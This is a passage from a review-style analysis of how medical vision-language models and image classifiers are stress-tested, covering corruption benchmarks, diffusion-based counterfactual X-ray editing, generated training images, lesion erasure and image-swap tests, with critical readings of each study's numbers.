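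SSIM can also make small shifts and rotations look severe. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025), a review of image quality in eye photographs, notes that SSIM is sensitive to displacement and may miss local changes that are medically important. If a small shift lowers SSIM a lot, the binary search will settle on a small shift and label it severe. The error can go the other way for missing MRI measurements. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025) describes an experiment by Breger and colleagues in which SSIM stayed fairly stable while brain scans visibly deteriorated. A tester who removed measurements until SSIM was low would damage the scans far more than expected from the SSIM value.

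SSIM has some advantages over simpler measures of pixel error, which *Similarity and Quality Metrics for MR Image-To-Image Translation* (2024) notes are not sensitive to blur. *Hardware Acceleration in Portable MRIs* (2025) argues that SSIM suits MRI because it reacts less to uniform brightness shifts, which are common in MRI images. Its rule of thumb is that a score above 0.9 is excellent and one below 0.8 may mean visible loss of structure. By that rule, three of the five levels in MedFM-Robust may contain visibly damaged images. But according to *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024), SSIM usually disagrees with human readers, and researchers keep using it largely because studies with several radiologists are slow and expensive.

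Liu and colleagues had three radiologists view each kind of degradation at a range of strengths. The radiologists marked the point where the diagnostic features were still intact and the point where diagnosis was hard but still possible. They then reviewed the degraded images alongside the accompanying questions and removed about 8.3%, including any that had lost the features needed to answer the question. These checks give much better assurance that the original answers still apply.

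It also makes different corruptions easier to compare. When severity is set by SSIM, a tester cannot tell whether differences in accuracy between corruptions come from the models or from the scale. Averaged over the mild and severe levels, the 40 models lost 2.0 points of accuracy to changes in brightness and contrast, 3.0 to blur and low resolution, 3.2 to noise, 4.6 to motion, and 5.4 to artefacts, most of which were specific to CT or MRI. Nearly all the motion cases were rotations, which a radiologist could undo by turning the image.

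VLMs are not ready to replace radiologists in judging image quality. Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026), in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, asked 16 open models, including MedGemma and Qwen3-VL, to rate image quality from 1 to 5. Pixelation lowered the ratings by 20.6% on average and brightness changes by 0.8%, which is plausible. However, some models rated corrupted mammograms higher than clean ones, by up to 31%. The models also rated the same clean image 14.7% lower on average when the prompt said it came from an old device.

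### Results by task

Cui and colleagues tested five VLMs (LLaVA-Med, MedGemma, MedGemma-1.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash) using 500 samples and three tasks. The results differ greatly between tasks.

In visual grounding, the model draws a box around a structure named in the question. MedGemma, after fine-tuning for the task, fell from 65.4% correct on clean images to 22.3% on perturbed ones, and MedGemma-1.5 fell from 69.2% to 29.0%. The general-purpose models, which had no fine-tuning, scored only 0–10%, so their robustness on this task is unknown. Compression and Gaussian noise reduced accuracy the most, by about 33 points each.

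Part of the reason is probably how strict the scoring is. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the reference box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, is at least 0.5. A box of exactly the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side scores

(2/3) ÷ (4/3) = 0.5,

so a slightly larger error turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Corruption that makes every box a little less accurate can therefore cause a large drop.

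Captioning performance hardly changed, falling by less than 0.02 on BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on how many short word sequences a caption shares with a reference caption. Cui and colleagues suggest that captions depend on broad features of the image that survive corruption. The choice of BLEU may also explain the small change, because the score takes little account of which words matter. "Fluid at the base of the right lung" shares most of its wording with "fluid at the base of the left lung", but a radiologist would call confusing the two a serious error. A stable BLEU score is therefore weak evidence that the captions were still correct.

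Answering multiple-choice questions about images fell between the two for most models. MedGemma lost 3.1 points and GPT-4o-mini about 6, while Gemini lost 36.1.

The study also tested segmentation models, which outline a structure pixel by pixel and write no text. Cui and colleagues report that 9 of the 15 most damaging perturbations for these models were specific to a type of scan, and conclude that general tests underestimate the risk. The count supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because the experiment used only 19 perturbations and the top 15 are most of them. In the fully fine-tuned models, scan-specific perturbations did more damage than general ones on skin lesions and on two structures at the back of the eye, but less on brain tumours and bowel polyps.

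### Gemini's 36-point drop

Gemini's fall from 67.0% to 30.9%, a relative drop of 54%, is the most striking result in the study, and it does not fit well with the rest. The questions came from *OmniMedVQA* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2024), where each has two to four options and random guessing scores 28.3% on the full set. Gemini was therefore only 2.6 points above chance, within the margin of error of about 4 points either way for 500 questions, which suggests that the perturbed images did not help it answer.

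Yet Cui and colleagues also say that the most damaging perturbations for this task, motion blur and Gaussian blur, cost around 8 points. An average cannot be larger than its largest member, so that figure cannot describe Gemini. Nor is it likely to be an average over all five models. Even if LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-1.5 had lost nothing, the mean loss over the five would be

(36.1 + 6.0 + 3.1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 9.0 points,

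and the worst perturbation must cost at least as much as the mean. The 8 points probably cover only the three medical models, whose losses were all below 8 on average. One caption in the study does refer to "three Med-VLMs".

That explains the mismatch in the numbers, but Gemini's drop is still odd. If the 30.9% is an average over all five severity levels, it includes level 1, where the images are barely altered. Suppose Gemini kept its 67% there. To bring the average down to 30.9%, it would have to average

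(5 × 30.9 − 67.0) ÷ 4 = 21.9%

on the other four levels, which is below guessing. Either Gemini was close to guessing even on mildly altered images, or many of its answers counted as wrong for some other reason.

Refusals or unreadable replies could explain Gemini's whole drop in accuracy without any loss of visual ability. If Gemini had given no usable answer to 54% of the perturbed questions and stayed 67% accurate on the others, it would have scored 30.8%. Cui and colleagues don't report how often either occurred, so this remains a guess.

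Results from Liu and colleagues make a purely visual explanation unlikely. They tested the same Gemini model on questions drawn partly from OmniMedVQA, and it scored 67.4% on clean images, 67.2% on mildly degraded images and 62.0% on severely degraded ones. They told the models to reply with a single letter and marked any reply without one as wrong, so frequent refusals would have lowered the score.

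| Model | Mean drop in MedFM-Robust | Drop on severe images in MedQ-Deg |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 36.1 points | 5.4 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0 points | 5.8 points |
| MedGemma | 3.1 points | 4.7 (4B version), 5.7 (27B version) |

The most degraded images in MedFM-Robust may well be worse than anything the radiologists allowed, but the other models were tested on the same images and lost about as much as they did in MedQ-Deg. Only Gemini's result differs greatly. The most likely cause is something in how that model was prompted or scored, so the 36 points should not count as a measure of how well Gemini handles poor images until someone repeats the test and publishes the raw replies.

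Accuracy fell by 3.1 to 8.6 points on severely degraded images across the 40 models in MedQ-Deg. Liu and colleagues call this a collapse, which seems too strong. Most of the drop came between the mild and severe levels, so averaging the two hides much of it. The team also asked each question ten times. Agreement between a model's answers did not fall along with its accuracy, so a hospital could not take consistent answers as a sign that an image was good enough. The models included GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which now have successors.

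### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a new task by training it further on examples. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is cheaper because it freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. A weight matrix W becomes

W + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α sets the size of the correction. For grounding, Cui and colleagues used r = 16 and α = 32. With a matrix of 1,024 by 1,024, LoRA then trains 32,768 numbers instead of about a million.

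Cui and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods on two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D. The score was again overlap divided by total area, this time averaged without a pass mark. It fell by an average of 0.048 with LoRA and 0.025 with full fine-tuning. According to the project page, it fell by 0.029 when only part of the model was trained and by 0.033 with adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model. LoRA's loss grew fastest with severity, from 0.028 at the lowest level to 0.065 at the highest.

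The average hides a lot of variation. These are the mean drops under general corruptions:

| Dataset | MedSAM, full | MedSAM, LoRA | SAM-Med2D, full | SAM-Med2D, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.106 |
| Brain tumours | 0.022 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| Optic disc | 0.011 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| Optic cup | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Bowel polyps | 0.046 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.048 |

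With MedSAM, LoRA's score dropped less than full fine-tuning's on three of the five datasets. Most of the overall gap in these drops comes from SAM-Med2D. But full fine-tuning scored higher on clean images in all ten comparisons, and it still scores higher after the drops are subtracted. A hospital with the resources for full fine-tuning would get better outlines from it on both clean and corrupted images.

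It is less clear whether LoRA itself makes the models less robust. Cui and colleagues describe a single learning rate and number of training rounds for all the segmentation models, and LoRA often needs a higher learning rate. On clean polyp images, SAM-Med2D scored 0.628 with LoRA and 0.826 with full fine-tuning, which suggests that the model had not learned the task properly with LoRA. A better-tuned LoRA version might also have been more robust.

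The evidence for VLMs is even thinner. Every model that could do visual grounding had been fine-tuned with LoRA, so the large drops on that task could come from LoRA, the task itself or the strict scoring. In *SURE-VQA*, Kahl and colleagues compared fine-tuning methods on medical image questions across three datasets and four types of distribution shift, and found that no method was consistently the most robust. LoRA did best on data similar to the training data. In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) even used LoRA with a few training examples to make a model more resistant to corruption. Their result and that of Cui and colleagues can both be right, because they were trying to improve an existing model, while Cui and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning.

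## How do image generators create cases that a test set lacks?

Some useful tests require changing what an image shows, whereas blur and noise only lower its quality. When air leaks into the chest and a lung collapses, a condition called pneumothorax, doctors often insert a chest drain to let the air out. The drain stays in for a while after the lung re-expands, and a classifier should then report no pneumothorax. But in CANDID-PTX, a chest X-ray dataset for training and testing such classifiers, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax. An image generator can create more of these images by removing the pneumothorax from X-rays that show both.

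### How diffusion models work

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers take real images and add random noise in many small steps until almost nothing of the original is left. After step *t*, the noisy image is

xₜ = √aₜ × x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) × noise,

where x₀ is the original image and aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. When aₜ is 0.64, for example, each pixel is 0.8 times its original value plus 0.6 times a random number. A neural network receives the noisy image and the step number, and learns to predict the noise.

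To generate an image, software starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the noise that the network predicts, until the image is clean. Different starting noise gives a different image.

Text steers the process. During training, the network usually also receives a description of each image, such as the conclusion of a radiology report, but sometimes the developers leave it out. The network can therefore make two predictions at every step, one with the user's prompt and one without, and the software exaggerates the difference between them:

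noise to remove = unprompted + w × (prompted − unprompted).

A larger *w* makes the image follow the prompt more closely.

### Why edit a real image?

If a tester generates one X-ray from the prompt "pneumothorax" and another from "no pneumothorax", the two images will show different invented people, with different ribs, hearts and positions. Editing one real X-ray keeps the patient and most of the image the same. Expert annotations can also remain usable, since an outline of the lungs still fits if the edit has not moved them.

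The editor must first find a route from noise back to the original image, a process called inversion. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) used a recent form of inversion in a chest X-ray editor trained on 487,680 images. The software makes a noisy version of the original for every step and records the correction the network needs to get from each version to the next cleaner one. Replaying these corrections with the original description gives back the original image, while using a new prompt gives an edited image that keeps much of the original structure.

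### Why RadEdit needs two masks

Editing an image with only a prompt can change too much. When Pérez-García and colleagues used LANCE, an earlier method without masks, to remove a pneumothorax from an X-ray, the chest drain disappeared too. Drains and pneumothorax usually occur together in the training images, so the generator had learned to associate them. The resulting X-ray had neither, and test sets already contain many such cases.

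Another earlier method, DiffEdit, changes only what lies inside a single mask. It draws the mask automatically, and the mask often included the drain. Even with a hand-drawn mask, freezing everything outside it can leave a visible seam. When DiffEdit added consolidation, a white area where fluid or cells fill the lung, it left a dark gap between the new patch and the heart.

RadEdit therefore uses one mask for what should change and another for what must stay:

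1. The tester supplies an edit mask covering the pneumothorax and a keep mask covering the drain.
2. The software inverts the X-ray and stores its noisy versions.
3. At each step, the network predicts the noise with and without the prompt, "No acute cardiopulmonary process". Inside the edit mask, the software uses the exaggerated prediction, with *w* set to 15. Everywhere else it uses the unprompted one.
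4. The software removes some noise.
5. Inside the keep mask, it replaces the result with the stored version of the original for that step.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the image is clean.

Areas outside both masks can still change slightly, which avoids the seam, but the prompt does not steer them towards a healthy X-ray. Where the masks overlap, the drain remains because the software restores it last. The team acknowledges that it cannot rule out unwanted changes, because RadEdit works on a compressed version of the image in which each cell represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels. A filter then discards edits whose effect on the image does not match the change in the text.

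### Three tests with RadEdit

Each test compared a model trained on narrow or biased data with one trained on more suitable data. None of the models takes text.

For the COVID-19 test, all positive training images came from one collection and all negative ones from another. The biased classifier could therefore separate them by side markers and framing, without using the lungs. RadEdit removed the signs of COVID-19 from positive images and kept everything else, which gave 2,774 test images. For the other test, it removed the pneumothorax (collapsed lung) and kept the chest drain.

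| Test | Classifier | Accuracy on original test set | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 signs removed | Biased | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 signs removed | Better trained | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax removed | Biased | 93.3% | 17.9% |
| Pneumothorax removed | Better trained | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The two accuracy columns measure different things because the original test sets contain both sick and healthy patients, while every edited image should count as disease-free. A classifier that always answered "healthy" would therefore score 100% on the edited images. In the COVID-19 test, the biased classifier still reported the disease in 94.5% of images after the editor had removed its signs.

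The biased classifier could have been right to report a pneumothorax if the edits had failed to remove it. That is unlikely, because the better-trained classifiers called most of the same images healthy. A later test also suggests that most RadEdit edits work. In *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, Afaq and Raza (2026) reran RadEdit on their own edit requests and had two blinded readers judge 240 results. The requested change was present in 92.1%, something else had changed in 7.1%, and 82.1% passed on every criterion. If 18% of the pneumothorax edits were also faulty, a classifier that reported a pneumothorax in every faulty image and got the rest right would still score 82%. The biased classifier scored 17.9%, far lower than faulty edits at that rate would explain.

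By the same calculation, faulty edits could account for all of the better-trained classifier's fall from 93.7% to 81.7%, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to a mild remaining bias.

Editing also produced a larger test set, with nearly 630 images that show a drain and no pneumothorax, compared with 16 in the original. This reduces the margin of error from up to 25 percentage points either way to about 4, although the smaller figure does not account for errors in the edits themselves.

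The third test was for models that outline the lungs. The team added abnormalities to mostly healthy X-rays and kept the original outlines as the answer key. The score is Dice, which is twice the overlap between the model's outlined area and the original one, divided by the sum of the two areas, and scaled from 0 to 100.

| Added to the X-ray | Model trained on mostly healthy patients | Model trained on varied patients |
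|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Pacemaker | 85.0 | 87.3 |
| Consolidation | 85.9 | 88.1 |

Training on varied patients helped, but the model trained this way still lost 8.2 points on images with pacemakers, compared with 12.4 for the other model. Some of the loss may come from the editor. The model trained on varied patients scored 78.9 when the team added oedema with LANCE and 93.9 when they used RadEdit. The model and the requested change were the same, so the choice of editor alone changed the score by 15 points, more than any drop in the table.

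RadEdit also requires the tester to suspect a particular weakness in advance and to have masks for every image. It can't be used for edits that would make the existing labels wrong. For example, enlarging the heart would change the outline of the lungs.

### Editors that need no hand-drawn masks

Editing without masks saves work but brings back the problem of linked findings. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) adds a disease to a chest X-ray from a text prompt alone. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic, though they saw no real images for comparison. When requested, six of the eight findings appeared in 89 to 99% of images. But an enlarged heart appeared in 35 to 50% of images when the prompt specified something unrelated, and in 92% when it specified oedema.

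The editor's accidental additions complicate the main result from Cooke and colleagues. They added one finding at a time to normal X-rays and found that four existing models also gave higher scores for other findings. When the editor added a lung mass, scores from Ark+, a large chest X-ray model, rose by 20 to 58 percentiles for every other finding. Cooke and colleagues see this as shortcut learning, in which a model relies on features that tend to accompany a disease. That is plausible for a hernia, which the editor rarely added by accident. However, a higher score for an enlarged heart may be correct if the editor also enlarged the heart.

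Newer editors try to learn where to make the change. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Guided Attention Regulation for Anatomically Consistent Counterfactual CXR Synthesis*, describe two common faults: distortion outside the target area, and unreliable rendering of small lesions. Afaq and Raza run two versions of the process side by side, one that follows the prompt and one that does not. A learned map mixes them at each step, and the software finally copies the original pixels back wherever the map shows no edit:

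final image = (1 − A) × original + A × edited,

where A is 0 outside the edited area and up to 1 inside it.

In the blinded review, 93.3% of the method's edits passed on every criterion, compared with 82.1% for RadEdit. In a larger test, 476 of 480 images kept their medical devices. A simpler version that only copied pixels back at the end reached 91.7% in the blinded review, so the mixing at each step added little. All the images came from one source collection, and the copying can't help if the map covers the wrong area.

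### Stress tests with Nano Banana

General-purpose generators are easier to obtain than specialised medical ones. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Nano Banana to edit real medical images and generate new ones. The tested models were again image classifiers that take no text.

One edit removed labels and side markers from 200 chest X-rays, half of them showing pneumonia. The AUROC of a classifier based on the Eva-X model was 0.965 before the edit and 0.967 after. Peng and colleagues cautiously conclude that the classifier did not rely strongly on those markers in this set. However, they had trained it on images from another collection, and the test would miss a shortcut learned there if the same markers were absent from the test images or equally common in images with and without pneumonia.

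Adding a small calcified granuloma, usually a harmless scar from an old infection, to the normal X-rays lowered the classifier's AUROC to 0.957. With 100 images in each group, there are 10,000 pairs of a sick and a healthy patient, and the classifier ranked about 80 more of them in the wrong order. Its average confidence that the normal images were normal fell from 0.754 to 0.721.

The effect is small, and its cause is uncertain. Nano Banana edited only the normal images, so the classifier may have responded to traces of editing instead of the granuloma. The classifier also could only label images "pneumonia" or "normal", and an X-ray with a granuloma is arguably not quite normal. A better control would be an equally small edit to the same images that adds no finding.

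The team also tested VisionFM, a model for eye disease, on edited photographs of the back of the eye. Adding shadows barely changed its AUROC, from 0.994 to 0.992, but lowered its AUPR, which is more sensitive to false alarms when a disease is rare, from 0.928 to 0.888.

A mild tessellated pattern, in which the deeper blood vessels show through the retina, had little effect on confidence in most diagnoses. A moderate pattern lowered average confidence from 0.996 to 0.822 for central serous chorioretinopathy, a build-up of fluid under the retina, and from 0.983 to 0.857 for preretinal haemorrhage. Confidence for two kinds of blocked retinal vein was unaffected. These averages don't show how many diagnoses were wrong, because confidence could have fallen a little on every image or far enough on a few to make them clear errors.

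### Plausible images with the wrong content

An expert rated the clinical plausibility of the 95 edited eye photographs at 4.21 out of 5 on average, with 4.56 for the tessellated ones and 3.90 for the shadowed ones. Images that Nano Banana generated from scratch also generally looked plausible, but they did not always match the prompt.

For one test, the team generated pairs of ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck, with one image in each pair meant to show a person with a higher body mass index (BMI). The images scored 4.00 out of 5 for plausibility, but the expert picked the intended image in only 18 of 50 pairs, picked the other in 16, and could not tell in 16. When the expert did choose, 53% of the answers were correct, which is about chance. Age was somewhat easier to judge, with two-thirds of the answers correct.

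Doppler ultrasound, which also measures blood flow, was harder to generate. The expert identified the intended degree of narrowing in 65.3% of cases, above the 25% expected from guessing among four grades. But the images scored only 3.47 for plausibility because their parts did not fit together. An artery could look narrow in the anatomical picture without the faster flow that narrowing should cause. Such an image has no single correct answer to score a model against.

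Expert feedback can improve generated images. Ten poor CT images, mostly with kidney stones that looked too round, had an average score of 3.10. After the team turned an expert's comments into editing instructions, the average rose to 4.30.

The quality of edits also depends on the generator. In *Med-Banana*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) had medical annotators score edits that added a disease to a healthy scan. The paper's 2026 revision reports average scores of 4.92 out of 10 for the original Nano Banana, 6.69 for Nano Banana 2 and 6.91 for GPT-Image-2. One of the AI judges scored all seven image editors between 7.69 and 8.01, so its scores didn't reflect most of the differences that the annotators saw.

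### Training on Nano Banana's images

Peng and colleagues also trained classifiers on generated images alone and tested them on real ones. Each set had 300 generated images, 220 of them for training. The comparison models for pneumonia and kidney stones were trained on equally small sets of real images. For retinal detachment, the comparison model was VisionFM, which had much more medical training.

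| Task and real test data | AUROC, generated images | AUROC, comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, Chest X-Ray dataset | 0.792 | 0.845 |
| Pneumonia, RSNA dataset | 0.877 | 0.908 |
| Kidney stones, CT | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Retinal detachment, public images | 0.963 | 0.937 |
| Retinal detachment, private images | 0.663 | 0.628 |

Training on generated images gave worse results in all three comparisons with a matched real set. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the study was not designed to show that the two kinds of training are equally good. The 95% interval for kidney stones, 0.600 to 0.823, is wide enough to allow a large difference. RoentGen-v2, a generator made for X-rays, produced images that did about as well as Nano Banana's on one X-ray test set and better on the other.

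Raw images from Nano Banana carried a watermark and often showed too much of the body. Cropping them raised the AUROC on the Chest X-Ray dataset from 0.643 to 0.792. Nano Banana's and VisionFM's scores fell equally sharply on private eye images, so those images were probably harder than the public ones. Nano Banana's fall could also mean that it was trained on the public images, but this is less likely.

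Generated images can also fill gaps in a real training set. Adding 120 generated ultrasound images meant to show people aged 40 to 44 raised the average AUROC for age-group prediction from 0.719 to 0.747. Adding 100 images meant to show people with a lower BMI reduced the average error of BMI predictions from 1.85 to 1.80 points. The expert could not reliably see BMI in such images, so that small gain may have come from something else in them.

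### Erasing lesions to test VLMs

Researchers in this area first used VLMs to check image edits. *PRISM* (2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaVA-Med to check whether an edited X-ray still shows fluid around the lung. This check works only if a VLM's answer depends on the part of the image that changed.

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. They took 219 images from colonoscopy, chest X-ray, breast ultrasound, MRI and CT, each with a lesion marked by experts. They erased the lesion with LaMa, an inpainting program that fills a hole in an image to match its surroundings. For a control image, they used LaMa to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. The models then answered the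 same yes-or-no question about each version, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?"

The control shows whether a model is reacting to the lesion or to signs of editing. Gurram and colleagues calculate

evidence sensitivity gap = share denied after erasure − share denied after control edit,

where "denied" means that the model answered "absent" or referred the case without deciding. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and so does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit. A perfect model scores 1. Gemini 4 Argon, the best of the nine, denied the lesion in 58.9% of erased images and about 11.9% of control images, a gap of 0.47.

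The nine models were right on 83 to 89% of images that contained the lesion, but they also reported a lesion in 41 to 62% of images from which it had been erased. Their error rates after erasure differed by about twenty points, while their accuracy on the lesion images differed by less than six, so an ordinary accuracy test would have missed this difference. None of the models reported a lesion when the image was plain grey, so the question alone did not produce their answers.

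Some of those reports may have been correct. About half of the questions asked only whether there was an abnormality, and another abnormality might have remained after the erasure. When the question named the finding, the range was somewhat lower, at 38 to 54%. An erasure can also leave signs outside the mask, such as brain tissue that a tumour has pushed aside. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 images after erasure with LaMa and in 17 of 36 after erasure with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model.

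The most useful result therefore comes from the 20 LaMa erasures that the specialists accepted. On these images, the nine models still reported the erased finding in an average of 43.3% of answers (95% interval 31.7 to 56.1%). The average over all 219 erased images was about 53%, so incomplete erasure explains part of the problem but probably not most of it. On unedited images without a lesion, the models reported one about 24% of the time on average. Those images did not always show the same parts of the body, but the gap suggests that the models sometimes infer a lesion from its surroundings. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 20 images, each checked by one specialist.

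## What happens when images or text are removed, swapped or reordered?

Removing the whole image, swapping it for another patient's, or reordering the inputs is simpler than erasing a lesion, which requires an editing program and a specialist to check the result. A model that still answers correctly without the image did not need it for that question. If reordering the inputs changes the answer, the model is relying on something other than the evidence or answering partly at random.

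In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran six such tests on VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All the models they tested now have successors.

### Removing the image

The questions came from multiple-choice quizzes about patients, published with images in two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). Gu and colleagues also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The text of these questions was often just "What is the diagnosis?" and five options, so guessing should score 20%. The table gives percent accuracy with the image, then without it.

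| Model | JAMA (1,141 questions) | NEJM (743) | NEJM, image needed (175) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 67.6 | 66.3 → 37.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8 → 74.9 | 80.0 → 65.0 | 67.4 → 37.1 |
| o3 | 84.8 → 82.7 | 80.9 → 67.0 | 61.7 → 37.7 |
| o4-mini | 80.5 → 78.4 | 75.9 → 66.5 | 58.9 → 33.7 |
| GPT-4o | 69.9 → 68.9 | 66.9 → 37.3 | 46.3 → 3.4 |

The small drops on JAMA probably reflect the questions more than the models, since clinicians rated most of the questions answerable from the text. It is harder to explain why four models in the last column scored clearly above blind guessing, which would usually get between 14% and 26% on 175 questions. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually refused to answer, which is the right response when the image is missing.

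The prompt told the models to reply only with an option, which discourages refusals, but models also describe missing images without such an instruction. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images without attaching the images or giving further instructions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and others confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Adding instructions typical of benchmark tests raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

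Asadi and colleagues also report that four commercial models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks without the images. These figures include lucky guesses, so they overstate how much the models worked out from the text. On yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six benchmarks, a model that scores 70% with the image and guesses at random without it would keep about 71% of its accuracy (50 ÷ 70).

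Refusals need careful scoring too. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 78.9% of questions without their images, but also to 38.4% of questions with the images attached. The empty replies to questions without images may therefore not all reflect caution.

### Changing the answer options

Gu and colleagues next shuffled the answer options on the 175 questions. Without the image, GPT-5 got 10 fewer right, which they take as a sign that it relies on the options' positions. With the image, it got 8 more right, which they attribute to chance or to less distraction from the wrong options. Both changes could easily be due to chance. Counting how many answers changed would have been more informative than comparing totals.

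Replacing the wrong options with ones from other questions had a much clearer effect. When all four were replaced, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell from 37.7% to 20.0%, the chance level. With the image, it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, because unrelated options are easy to rule out.

The fall to 20% suggests that GPT-5 had needed the original set of options to guess well, either because it had seen the question before or because the wrong options resembled the right one in a way that pointed to it. If it had simply favoured diseases that are often quiz answers, it would probably still have beaten chance against random alternatives.

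In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such giveaways by editing them out. In 306 questions, the right option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others. Evening out these differences lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average, although the image and the right answer stayed the same. In another 101 questions, removing words such as "always" and "never" from the wrong options lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. Some of the drop may have another cause, since editing a wrong option can also make it more plausible.

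### Swapping the image

Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that made a formerly wrong option correct. Accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% for GPT-5, from 80.8% to 47.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 76.7% to 52.5% for o3 and from 71.7% to 37.5% for o4-mini. It rose from 36.7% to 41.7% for GPT-4o.

They conclude that the models had learned to pair particular images with particular answers and failed to adjust. The results support a weaker claim. If GPT-5 had ignored the new images and repeated its old answers, it would have been right at most 16.7% of the time, the share it got wrong at first. It therefore switched to the new correct answer in at least 35% of cases.

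The replacement images came from a Google search and may have been harder to read. In one published example, all five models answered Paget disease for an image that was supposed to show an aneurysm, and none repeated the original answer, Chiari malformation. The error seems to come from a misread or unsuitable image rather than a memorised pairing.

Using two replacement images per question gives a better control. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked eight open-weight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. They then swapped in one X-ray from a patient with the same correct answer and one from a patient with the opposite answer. A model that uses the image should change its answer only after the second swap, so they calculate, for answers that were right at first,

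image use = share changed by opposite swap − share changed by same-answer swap.

A perfect reader would score 100 points. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 22.7 (48.4 − 25.7), MedGemma-1.5-4B scored 29.6 and Gemma-4-26B scored 30.9. An image classifier that takes no text scored higher than all three, at 41.8. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 0 because it answered "yes" to everything, and Mistral Small 4 scored 1.4 because its answers changed about as often after one swap as after the other.

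Much of this did not show up in ordinary accuracy. A text-only version of MedGemma, which never received an X-ray, scored 55.3% overall and beat two of the VLMs. It scored 91.8% on the questions where every finding was present, by answering "yes" nearly every time.

Swapping a whole image cannot show that a model used the finding itself, because another patient's X-ray also differs in other ways. Gurram and colleagues raise this objection to all whole-image tests, so they erased only the lesion.

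### Reordering a brain scan

An MRI scan is a stack of images, called slices, and a radiologist can scroll through it in either direction. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the direction affects the output of four VLMs. The scans came from 90 patients, half with glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half with a metastasis, which spreads there from a cancer elsewhere. Laboratory tests on tissue had confirmed every diagnosis.

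Each patient had a T1CE scan, which uses a contrast agent to highlight the tumour, and a T2 scan, which shows the swelling around it. The models had to choose glioblastoma, metastasis or "unsure". The researchers then reversed or shuffled the slices, or left the images unchanged and either swapped the order of the two diagnoses in the prompt or reworded it. The last four columns give the percentage of diagnoses that changed.

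| Model and scan | Original accuracy (%) | Slices reversed | Slices shuffled | Diagnoses in opposite order | Prompt reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T1CE | 80.0 | 11.1 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, T2 | 63.3 | 21.1 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.4, T1CE | 72.2 | 5.6 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4, T2 | 52.2 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, T1CE | 60.0 | 7.8 | 11.1 | 14.4 | 8.9 |
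| Qwen3-VL-32B, T2 | 45.6 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 16.7 | 5.6 |
| MedGemma-27B, T1CE | 63.6 | 23.9 | 19.3 | 59.1 | 19.3 |
| MedGemma-27B, T2 | 47.8 | 48.9 | 57.8 | 67.8 | 27.8 |

MedGemma, the only medical model of the four, was by far the least stable. It diagnosed 43 of the T2 scans correctly at first, but 24 of those answers became wrong or "unsure" when the prompt listed the diagnoses in the opposite order.

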